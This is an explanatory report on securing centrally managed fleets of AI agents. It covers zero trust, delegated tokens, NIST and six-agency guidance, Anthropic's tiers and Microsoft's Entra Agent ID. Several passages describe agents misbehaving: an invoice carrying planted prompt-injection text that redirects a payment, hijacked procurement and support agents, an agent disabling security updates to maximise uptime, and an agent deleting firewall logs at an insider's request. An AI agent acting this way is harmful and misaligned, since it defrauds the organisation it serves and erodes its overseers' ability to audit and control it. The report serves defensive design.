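# Security architectures for fleets of AI agents under central control

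## Agent fleets, control planes and zero trust

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail client or a payment system, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent fleet is a large number of such agents that an organisation manages from one platform. Some organisations now run fleets of hundreds or thousands of agents. This raises an old question in computer security about how much one central system should decide and hold for the whole fleet, and how much each agent, or the checks around it, should be able to decide alone.

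The control plane is the part of the platform that manages the agents. It keeps a register of them and issues the credentials they use to prove their identity. It also holds the rules on what they may do, collects logs, distributes updates, and can stop one agent or all of them. The agents' work, such as emails, payments and database queries, travels through the data plane. Google sells the pieces under separate names. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, Agent Registry catalogues tools and destinations, Agent Identity issues credentials, and Agent Gateway enforces access policies when agents call those destinations. All three were generally available by the end of July 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*.

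Laptops and phones managed from one console also form a fleet, as do robotaxis run from one operations centre. They differ from language-model agents but depend on a control plane in much the same way, so a control-plane failure in one of these fleets is some evidence of what a similar failure could do to a fleet of agents.

### Zero trust and its components

Security for such a platform usually starts with zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network. It never trusts a request based on where it comes from, and checks each one against identity, policy and context. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published as SP 800-207, is the standard account. The older practice was to defend the network's perimeter and give anyone logged in inside it broad access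 to resources, so an intruder who got through could move from one system to another with little to stop him.

Rose and colleagues compare the old arrangement to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. It also applies least privilege, which means a subject (a person, program or device asking for access) gets only the rights its task needs, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

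How often zero trust checks access is less clear than its slogan suggests. The NIST definition refers to "least privilege per-request access decisions", but under one of the principles that follow, access is granted per session and trust may have been evaluated "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person reading a few documents, but it matters more for an agent, which can do a great deal in one session.

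Three components control access. The policy engine decides whether to grant a request. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource and generating any token (a digital credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do). NIST calls these two together the policy decision point, and many products merge them. The policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource and lets the request through or blocks it. All three communicate over the control plane, which ordinary machines on the network cannot reach directly. Only the enforcement point connects to both the control plane and the data plane. The design also requires that nobody can reach a resource except through an enforcement point, because any other route would bypass the access controls.

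Calling a product "zero trust" does not establish where its decisions are made. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practice guide, describes zero trust architecture as a set of concepts and principles rather than a technical specification that builders can comply with.

### One payment, step by step

Take an invented company where Maria, a finance clerk, asks an agent to deal with the day's invoices. One of them is for $430.

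The control plane gave the agent a name and a certificate when the company deployed it. Google follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying pieces of software, or workloads. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain (the organisation or environment whose root keys verify the workload's identity) followed by the workload's own identifier. Google's certificates last 24 hours, and the platform renews them automatically. The certificate proves the agent's identity but gives it no permissions.

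The model reads the invoice and produces a tool call, a structured message that names a function (here, a payment) and its arguments (the supplier, account and amount). Before any money moves, the agent must show that it acts for Maria. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to do this within OAuth, a family of standards for letting one program use a service on a person's behalf. The agent sends Maria's token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one that is valid only for making payments at the payment service. The server returns a token that can name Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. In the specification's main example, the new token expires after one minute.

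The call now reaches the enforcement point, a gateway. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a design in which the agent and gateway authenticate each other. The agent's token works only with the agent's certificate, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it from another machine.

The next step is to decide whether to allow the payment. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a similar rule for a tool that pays refunds, written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. The rule permits a refund if the user is called John and the amount is below $500. If it named Maria and invoices instead, it would permit the $430 payment. Cedar denies a request if no rule matches it, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The example also shows, presumably by accident, how a policy can differ from what its author intended. AWS gives the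 requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so Cedar would deny a refund of exactly $500.

The gateway lets approved calls through. Google adds another check at the resource. This check compares a cryptographic proof made when the agent received its identity with one made at the gateway, and admits the call only if the same private key produced both. The policy engine logs both approvals and denials. When a Google agent acts for a user, the logs show the agent's identity and the user's.

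This sequence doesn't establish that the invoice is genuine. The rule checks only a name and an amount, so fifty forged invoices for $430 would each pass. Rose and colleagues distinguish singular evaluation, which considers each request alone, from contextual evaluation, which also considers the subject's recent history, and they prefer the latter. In their example, a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly asks for more than 100. A contextual engine can raise an alert, while a singular one may miss the change. The contextual engine needs every subject's history, which is a reason to centralize decisions.

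### Central and per-unit postures

In a centralised posture, one system decides access and holds the keys for the whole fleet. In a per-unit posture, each agent or device carries its own identity, limits and checks, and can apply them without the centre. These are the ends of a range. Four separate functions can each sit nearer one end or the other:

| Function | At the centre | At the unit |
|---|---|---|
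| Issuing identity | One authority signs every credential | Each machine or domain vouches for its own agents |
| Writing policy | One team sets the rules for the fleet | The owner of each resource or agent sets its rules |
| Deciding | Enforcement points ask one policy engine | Each enforcement point evaluates its own copy of the rules |
| Enforcing | All traffic passes through one gateway | A check stands at each agent or resource |

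Real systems mix the columns, sometimes within one row. SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard, splits the issuing of identity between a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it is unrelated to AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that the server holds the signing keys and a list of the conditions under which a workload may have a given identity. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. When a program requests its identity, the helper queries the operating system about that program, compares the answer with the list, and hands over a certificate from its cache. Attestation means gathering such evidence of what software is running, and where, before granting access.

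A service that receives the certificate checks it against root certificates it already holds, so it doesn't need to contact the server for each check. It still depends on the centre for updates to those root certificates. Under SPIFFE's rules, an operator revokes a key by issuing a new set of keys that omits it, and a service that still has the old set will keep accepting the revoked key. Local copies therefore tend to lengthen the revocation window, which is the time between withdrawing a permission and the moment every enforcement point stops honouring it.

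Organisations most naturally keep policy writing central, but Rose and colleagues want the people responsible for the data and the business process to set the minimum requirements for each resource. Access decisions can be made centrally or locally. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) keeps keys and policies in central stores, but each enforcement point does its own verification. Enforcement can also be central or distributed. Google Cloud offers to route all agent traffic through one gateway (*What's new in IAM*), and the deployment patterns in the NIST text range from a single portal, which needs no software on the user's machine, to a program on every laptop paired with a gateway in front of every resource.

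A per-unit check should sit outside the AI model. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, does not treat the language model's output or an agent's report on its own security as authoritative in access decisions. AWS likewise puts its checkpoint outside the model, where the model cannot bypass it. "Security at the agent" here means a guard in the software around the model, which works even when the model goes wrong.

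### Where agents strain the model

Zero trust was developed for people using their devices and for programs with fixed jobs. An agent usually acts for someone else, and many current systems lose track of who that is. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents on the company's own platform that log in with a fixed identifier and secret. Messages between agents carry no user identity, and the tools behind them sometimes accept one shared credential with broad access. When a payment request arrives, for example, nothing in it identifies the user it was made for.

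Token exchange fixes this for a single hop if the token records delegation. With impersonation, the alternative, the token names only Maria, so the payment service cannot tell the agent from her. In longer chains, a token can list earlier actors, nested one inside the next, but Jones and colleagues allow the receiving service to consider only the subject and the current actor for access control. The service therefore may not refuse a payment because the token shows that a suspect agent handled it two steps earlier. Cancelling Maria's original token also does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. Proposals to close such gaps were still drafts in 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for users, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan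 and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for validating a whole chain.

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because it requires someone to list in advance what a subject needs. A payroll program makes the calls its programmers wrote, but an agent told to settle a supplier's complaint may decide to search the mail archive, reopen an order or issue a credit. Whoever sets its permissions has to guess which of these it will need. The agent gets stuck if the permissions are too narrow, while overly broad ones give it rights that it seldom uses and an attacker could exploit.

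*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by checking each step the agent takes instead of the request. This catches forbidden steps but is less effective against a harmful series of permitted ones. In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of Teleport argues that individually authorised actions can be destructive together, and that groups of agents need limits of their own. Teleport sells access controls for agents, so Webber has a commercial interest in this argument, but the example of the fifty invoices also supports it.

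Webber also asks what happens when an agent spawns 25 clones to finish a task. If the clones share their parent's credential, the log doesn't show which one acted, and an operator cannot cut off one without cutting off all. Giving each clone its own identity solves both problems but adds cleanup work. On Google's platform, deleting an agent leaves its permissions in the policy until someone removes them by hand. These are mostly harmless, since a replacement agent gets a new identifier even if its name and code are the same, but they will accumulate in a fleet that creates and discards agents all day. *Agent-ZTA* addresses security events that affect one agent in a delegation chain. Its design reports the event both up and down the chain and restricts only the operations that the event concerns.

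The most difficult case is an agent hijacked by prompt injection, in which text planted in what the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose Maria's invoice includes a line in tiny print that directs the agent to pay a different account. The model receives both her request and the invoice as text, and may follow the instruction in the invoice. The agent's certificate and token are still valid, and $430 is still under the $500 limit, so these checks don't stop the payment. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that knowing who is asking, and in what context, is necessary but insufficient, because a correctly authenticated agent can still depart from its task after being hijacked.

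This is a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using authority that they lack. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there let users name a file for its debugging output. As UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, summarize the attack, the compiler could write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users could not. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system correctly found that the compiler could write there but did not check whether the user could, and the compiler wrote over the bills. The story convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are references to a resource that carry their own permission, so that a program never has to rely on its general authority.

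A delegated token is a partial solution, since it can limit the agent to what Maria herself may do. It would not stop the agent from paying the doctored invoice, because Maria is allowed to pay invoices. A list of approved supplier accounts would stop the payment, if someone had written it into the policy.

Zero trust therefore does not prevent the hijacking, but it can limit the blast radius, meaning how much of the fleet, or of what the fleet can reach, is exposed when one component is compromised. Rose and colleagues make a similarly limited claim about human accounts, that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach but should get no further. They also foresaw that attackers might trick software agents that administer security. For agents in general, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still consulting in May on how zero trust applies to AI systems (NCCoE,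 2026).

### When the decision-maker fails

Most of these remedies increase reliance on the control plane, which must issue more identities, exchange more tokens and evaluate more steps. Rose and colleagues described the danger of this reliance before agents were common, in two sections of their list of threats.

Section 5.1 of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) covers subversion of the policy engine and policy administrator. Enterprise resources cannot communicate without the approval of these two components, so whoever controls them decides which resources can communicate. A staff member with access to the engine's rules can make an unapproved change or a mistake that disrupts the whole enterprise. A compromised policy administrator can grant access to resources that policy would otherwise block. *Zero Trust Architecture* recommends configuring and monitoring both components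 properly, and logging and auditing every change. This advice is sound, but it is better at detecting misuse than preventing it, because enforcement points still carry out commands from a compromised administrator.

Section 5.2 covers loss of contact with the decision components. An attacker can flood them with traffic or divert the route to them, and a hosting provider can accidentally take them offline. Such an error "could prevent an entire enterprise from functioning", according to the section. An attacker can also cause partial damage by blocking the traffic of one branch office. The section recommends a well-secured cloud host or copies in several locations, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

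However, replicating a policy engine does not protect against subversion, because every replica will apply the same bad rule. A fixed limit held at each agent could help against both threats if the centre cannot easily rewrite it, but that restriction would also hinder the centre when it has good reason to tighten the limit quickly.

Designers can choose whether an enforcement point that cannot reach the policy engine fails closed, refusing requests, or fails open, allowing them. In the system the NIST text describes, nothing connects without permission, so it fails closed and an outage stops work. Failing open keeps the business running but lets attackers gain access by disabling the policy engine. An enforcement point can also keep applying the last rules it received until they expire, which shortens the stoppage but means that revoked permissions can keep working until then.

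The choice between failing open and failing closed also matters for stopping agents, because the stop command travels over the same control plane. If contact fails, an operator may be unable to halt a running agent. Enforcement points that fail closed will still keep the agent away from protected resources, while those that fail open will let it continue to use them.

Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors and found that most products relied on the cloud for robustness. They also found that buyers would have to combine several products, so losing one component could cause cascading failures. They described a policy engine that stays reachable during an attack but cannot reach all its enforcement points. They did not claim to know how these failures play out in practice, and they listed the choke points of such systems as a subject for research.

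## What six cyber agencies and NIST ask for

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint, non-binding advice on AI agents. The other five are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Much of the advice is deliberately ordinary security practice, because the agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes and to follow established frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-207.

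### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The privilege scenario involves a procurement agent.

An organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust whatever it does. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection further.

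The agencies class this as a confused deputy problem, like that of the compiler at Tymshare. They don't explain how an attacker who controls a minor tool gains control of the agent, but a later passage suggests prompt injection through the text that tools return to the model.

Several of the agencies' controls would have helped, though not equally. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attacker could do. A list of approved tools and versions would have kept out an unknown tool, but not an approved one that an attacker had compromised. Rechecking permissions at every call would have helped less, because the agent did have the right to approve payments. Human approval of each large payment would probably have stopped the theft if the person approving it had looked at the contract.

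Repeated checks matter more in the design and configuration scenario, where a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and then relies on cached authorisation decisions. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component uses those cached decisions to reach sensitive account functions. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

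Behaviour risks include an agent pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted, such as disabling security updates to maximise uptime. They also include manipulation. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install a security update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it deletes the logs.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until they strain the system's resources. Some begin to produce false output, which others accept, and one selects a malicious tool that compromises a neighbouring agent. In the accountability scenario, several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it. The agencies give no figures for how often these failures happen, so the five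 classes are useful as a checklist but offer little help in deciding which risk to tackle first.

### Controls for a fleet

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and to use mutual TLS when it calls services or other agents. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web connections, where usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do. This does not ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny a message, although the agencies say it does, because mutual TLS leaves no signed copy of the message for a third party to check. Signed commands, which the agencies recommend separately, do provide one.

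A trusted registry lists the fleet's agents and ties each identity to an authorised role. Services refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and operators periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. This makes it harder to slip an unknown agent into the fleet, but it also makes the registry a valuable target, because anyone who can add an entry can give their own agent a legitimate identity.

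The agencies suggest separate roles for an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator (the agent that makes changes), with clear boundaries between them. Delegated authority should expire, and there should be a record of who granted what to whom. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. Agents should also use attestation to prove that they run the expected code, although this would not detect a prompt injection, which leaves the code unchanged.

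Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs. The log restriction would have protected the firewall logs in the patching scenario.

The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, and a human's approval as well for high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents is a limited safeguard, because agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned document may all make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a rogue agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

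### One decision point, no single point of failure

The agencies advise organisations to verify identity and authorisation "using a centralised policy decision point for each request". They also advise defence in depth, or overlapping layers of security, partly to avoid single points of failure. They don't discuss how these two recommendations fit together. A component that every agent must consult before every action is a single point of failure, open to both the takeover and the loss of contact that Rose and colleagues described.

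The conflict may be partly one of wording, because the agencies don't define "centralised". It could mean that one authority writes the rules while many copies of the decision point apply them. The agencies' other recommendations deal well with a compromised agent and partly with an outage at the centre, but offer little against a takeover of the centre.

Under fail-safe defaults, agents should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. If losing contact with the decision point counts as uncertain, the fleet fails closed, and reviewers receive questions from the whole fleet at once. The default may never be triggered during a takeover, because an attacker who controls the decision point can send clear approvals.

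Graceful degradation means that agents keep some functions when others fail. This is hard to combine with a central check on each request, because an agent that cannot reach the check cannot do anything that needs permission. Some authority therefore has to be available locally. An enforcement point with its own copy of the rules can still examine the user and amount in each new request. In the customer-support scenario, the harm came from cached decisions, which skip that examination. Local rules with a short expiry would satisfy most of what the agencies ask for, although they lengthen the revocation window and the agencies don't propose them.

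Isolation contains a compromised agent, but not a compromised centre if every domain relies on the same decision point. Giving each high-risk domain its own decision point would help with both. The advice on separate domains allows this but does not call for it.

The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems and hard limits that agents cannot override. They also want organisations to log and audit changes to privileges. But the human approvals they describe apply to what agents do. The agencies don't ask for a second person's approval when an administrator changes the rules for the whole fleet, the change that could do the most damage.

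### Low-risk tasks only

The joint advice recommends in its introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", though it also notes there that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Later pages give procedures for high-stakes actions, which the recommendation would rule out. The conclusion is less strict, advising organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually.

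Organisations have already gone further. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes them rapidly deploying agents for work that includes customer service, software development and enterprise security. People commonly share their own credentials with agents. Many also run agents on their own machines under their own accounts, so the agent can act as the user and reach whatever the user can. Such an agent is not confined to non-sensitive work, even if its task is to tidy a spreadsheet, because it can access much more than the task requires.

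Refusing to allow agents also creates risks. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) argues that it leads to "shadow adoption", where employees connect agents anyway and the security team has no data on them. Clinton is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which sells agents and has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible given how readily people share their passwords with agents. If a rule covers only low-risk tasks, the security team has no plan for the agents it discovers later.

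### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST began with the narrower question of how an organisation can identify an agent and control what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would cover agents inside an enterprise and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Its suggested uses include agents that take security actions and agents that deploy software, neither of which is obviously low-risk.

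Most of the candidate standards were designed for people and ordinary software. The candidates include SPIFFE, OAuth and OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth with information about who has logged in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and data, already uses OAuth for authorisation. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, so it could help an operator remove a retired agent from all of them. Next Generation Access Control puts users, resources and rules into one graph and can change a policy in response to an event.

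Booth and colleagues also listed open questions. They asked whether an agent's identity should last or disappear with its task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's keys. They asked how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. They also asked how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see it. None of the questions concerns what agents should do when the identity or authorisation service is down.

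The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a November talk. NIST also received filings on a separate request about agent security. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) groups the identity company Okta with Cloudflare, Ericsson and others that favour unique verifiable credentials, narrow authorisation, and revocation at machine speed. They want revocation that fast because an agent can do a lot during a delay that would be tolerable for a person.

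The August post draws on the responses to the concept paper. Besides shared credentials and local accounts, Fisher and Galluzzo criticise long-lived keys, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval. A static API key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who copies it can call the service. They recommend short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens tied to the holder's key, as in Google's design. They also observe that agents on local machines make a central register of identities hard to maintain. An organisation can have a good control plane and still not know about many of its agents.

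Their warning about human approval applies to the joint advice. Attackers already bombard people with login prompts until someone accepts one, and an agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to click "allow" in the same way. The six agencies rely on human approval for high-impact actions and on human review whenever an agent is uncertain, and both safeguards depend on keeping the number of requests low.

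In a public comment under the post, Hushmesh, a company working on cryptographic identifiers, argues that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organisation that runs it, including that organisation's operators, key management and policy systems. Anyone who accepts the agent's certificate therefore depends on all of these. Hushmesh has its own architecture to promote, but it is right about this dependence, which better tokens don't remove.

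On 15 September NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, set out ten tenets on 27 October. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions where the agent cannot alter them. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

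The practice guide is not out yet. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and includes a summary of the responses. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under a September 2026 executive order.) So far, NIST has provided principles and a list of promising standards, but no tested design for a fleet.

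### Anthropic's tiers and its test

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), published on 27 May, introduces a more graded scheme with three tiers of security. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and lists the controls under those names. Both companies have an interest in the subject. Anthropic sells agents that run on its Claude models and benefits if companies conclude that they can deploy agents safely, and Pomerium sells access-control software.

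| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates and mutual TLS | Keys held in security hardware, with attestation |
| Access | Permissions by role, with refusal as the default | Rules that consider context, and temporary extra rights | A new authorisation decision at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only the callers their policies name | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |
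| Response | Alert thresholds and triage | Learned baselines and automatic containment | Machine-learning analysis and scripted responses |

The six agencies recommend making an access decision on every request, but they don't rank this against their other controls. Anthropic puts it in its top tier, which Pomerium describes as aspirational for most organisations. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber says most organisations are still in the first two of the four stages of CISA's zero-trust maturity model, even before they add any agents. A small company can at least use Anthropic's tiers to decide where to start, though Anthropic expects each tier's controls to become standard for the tier below.

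The guide's best-known idea is a test for any control: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" The wording comes from *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary on the guide. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) had explained the reasoning in April. Extra network hops, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message used to discourage attackers because getting past them took time and effort, but an AI system can keep working through them. Hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path hold up better.

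One objection in the commentary is that a patient attack costs money, because attackers pay for the model's tokens (the units of text it processes) like everyone else. That cost may protect low-value targets, but it is weak protection for a company's payment system, particularly if exploits are cheap to produce. Resilient Cyber quotes the guide's estimate that AI has cut the marginal cost of turning a vulnerability into an exploit to a matter of dollars.

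In the joint advice, the registry that refuses unknown keys does better on this test than reputation scores and prompt-injection filters, which an attacker can keep probing. Rate limits are harder to classify. Anthropic's April post lists them among the controls that merely add friction, while Resilient Cyber lists them among the hard boundaries that agents cannot override. Both can be right, because a limit on login attempts only slows an attacker, while a limit of ten payments an hour caps the loss from a hijacked agent if someone notices within a few hours.

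The guide is less clear about who should stop an agent. According to Resilient Cyber, it recommends automatic session termination and credential revocation at the Enterprise tier, but also calls for humans to decide on containment. Automatically revoking one suspect agent's credentials causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but a false alarm that cut off a whole fleet could halt the business, so a human should probably make that decision.

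The test also considers only attacks. Anthropic recommends automatic updates wherever an organisation can tolerate an outage caused by a bad update, with signed updates from trusted suppliers installed directly. A signature makes it very hard for an outsider to insert a malicious update, but an update that a supplier broke by accident would still carry a valid signature and could reach every agent in the fleet.

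## Microsoft's Agent 365 and Entra Agent ID

Microsoft sells a control plane that covers much of what the six agencies and NIST ask for, including a separate identity for each agent. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by 17 November, about six months after its launch, according to Microsoft (2026).

Agent 365 is the console administrators use to install, block or remove agents. It also keeps a register of the agents, with their owners, activity and estimated risk. Entra Agent ID gives the agents their identities. It is part of Entra ID, the service that signs people and programs in to Microsoft's cloud and issues their tokens.

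Each customer has a tenant, a separate space on the shared platform with its own directory of users and programs. A program's account in that directory is called a service principal, and Microsoft built agent identities as a special kind of one. This design let companies monitor agents much as they already monitored other programs, but it also contributed to a serious flaw in 2026.

### Creating an agent

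To build an agent on this platform, a developer first creates a blueprint, a template for agents of one type. Doing this in the admin centre requires the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role. The blueprint records what the agents are for and which permissions they need, and it holds the credentials they all use to authenticate. A service then uses those credentials to request a new agent identity through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's cloud. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part series by the security company Datadog.

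The invoice agent now has an identifier, and it can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. It has no password, key or certificate of its own. If it needs a mailbox or a place in Teams, an administrator can also give it a user account like an employee's.

An administrator must approve the agent's permissions. If the administrator approves them for the blueprint, every agent made from it in that tenant inherits them. Datadog points out that inherited permissions don't appear on the individual agent's record, so a reviewer who opens only the invoice agent's record would miss them.

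All these decisions are central, and the payment service plays no part in them. However, Conditional Access, the policy engine in Entra ID, doesn't apply when a blueprint requests the token it needs to create an agent, so companies have to control creation through roles and permissions instead. Every blueprint in a tenant comes with permission to create agents, and Bertram (2026) explains in *Entra Agent IDs* that the only way to revoke it is to disable or remove the blueprint in that tenant.

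### Getting a token

The invoice agent compiles a list of unpaid bills every night. Because no user is present, it needs a token in its own name. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the two exchanges required to get one. In the first, the blueprint presents its credential to Entra ID, specifies the agent, and receives an intermediate token that cannot be used to access Microsoft Graph. In the second, the agent presents the intermediate token as its own credential and requests access to one resource. Entra ID checks that the intermediate token came from the agent's own blueprint, applies Conditional Access, and issues an access token.

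Microsoft offers a helper program that runs beside the agent and fetches tokens for it, so the agent doesn't need to handle the blueprint's credential. If the program and the agent are properly separated, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can misuse its current token but cannot read the credential.

When Maria asks for a payment, the agent uses the on-behalf-of flow described in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*. Maria signs in to an application, which passes her token to the agent. The agent sends her token and the intermediate token to Entra ID, which checks both before issuing a token with Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent cannot ask Maria for consent, so an administrator must approve the necessary permissions on the blueprint beforehand.

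Entra ID controls access centrally in both cases, but it applies different policies. For the nightly list, it applies the policies for agents, such as one that refuses tokens to any agent with a high risk rating. For Maria's payment, it applies the policies for Maria, because Microsoft evaluates Conditional Access against the subject of the token. A company that blocks only its agents' identities therefore does not block the work they do for users.

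The risk ratings were still in preview in early November. In July, Datadog had found a Microsoft page describing all risk detections for agents as "offline", and could not tell whether the feature was fully enabled. "Offline" may only mean that detection runs after a sign-in instead of during it, but a risky agent could then still get a token before its rating changed.

Conditional Access also covers only resources that Entra ID secures. If the company's bank accepts an API key, the agent can use the key to make payments without going through Entra ID.

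### What the payment service checks

The payment service receives the token and validates it locally. Microsoft's guide for developers on its Chinese cloud lists four checks. The service verifies that the signature is genuine, that Entra ID issued the token, that the token is meant for this service, and that it contains a marker that identifies the blueprint and appears only in agents' tokens. None of these checks covers the supplier or the amount, so the $500 limit on Maria's invoices needs a separate rule, at the payment service or at a gateway in front of it.

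Entra ID usually applies its policies only when it issues a token, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains. One central decision then covers everything the agent does with that token, whereas the six agencies want a central decision on each request. The tokens in Datadog's tests lasted just under an hour, long enough for an agent to make hundreds of payments.

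Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, which lets a resource reject a token before it expires after certain events, such as someone disabling the account. But according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this works for software identities only on requests sent to Microsoft Graph. A company's own payment service would keep accepting a disabled agent's token until it expired, unless the company built its own check.

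### Stopping the agent

Microsoft offers several ways to stop an agent, and they differ more than their names suggest. Two of them apply to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents.

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block a Foundry agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | Users reaching it through Teams and Copilot | The agent keeps running and works through other channels |
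| Stop a Foundry agent application | The application, on every channel | Its settings, ready for a restart |
| Disable an agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Tokens it already holds |
| Disable a blueprint | New tokens for every agent made from it | Tokens they already hold |
| Block all agents with Conditional Access | New tokens for agents across the tenant | Existing tokens, and the creation of new agents |
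| Delete a blueprint | The blueprint, then all its agents | Records that administrators can restore for 30 days |

"Block" is the easiest option to misunderstand. An administrator who chose it in an emergency would hide a Foundry agent from many of its users but leave it running. "Stop" halts the agent, but Microsoft supports this only for agents that a developer has published as applications. It also requires a role on the underlying Azure resources. A Global Administrator (the role with the widest powers in a tenant) can assign themselves that role, but an AI Administrator cannot. Stopping an application that serves several tenants stops it for all of them.

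According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, blocking every agent in a tenant takes three Conditional Access policies. One blocks agents acting as themselves, another blocks agents' user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents. The instructions state that a disabled agent gets no new tokens, but they don't cover the tokens it already holds. Most resources validate tokens locally, which implies that they will keep accepting those tokens until the tokens expire.

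Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) reports that sponsors can disable an agent but cannot re-enable it. This is sensible because Maria's manager could shut down a misbehaving invoice agent at once, while an intruder using the manager's account could interrupt work but not re-enable a disabled agent.

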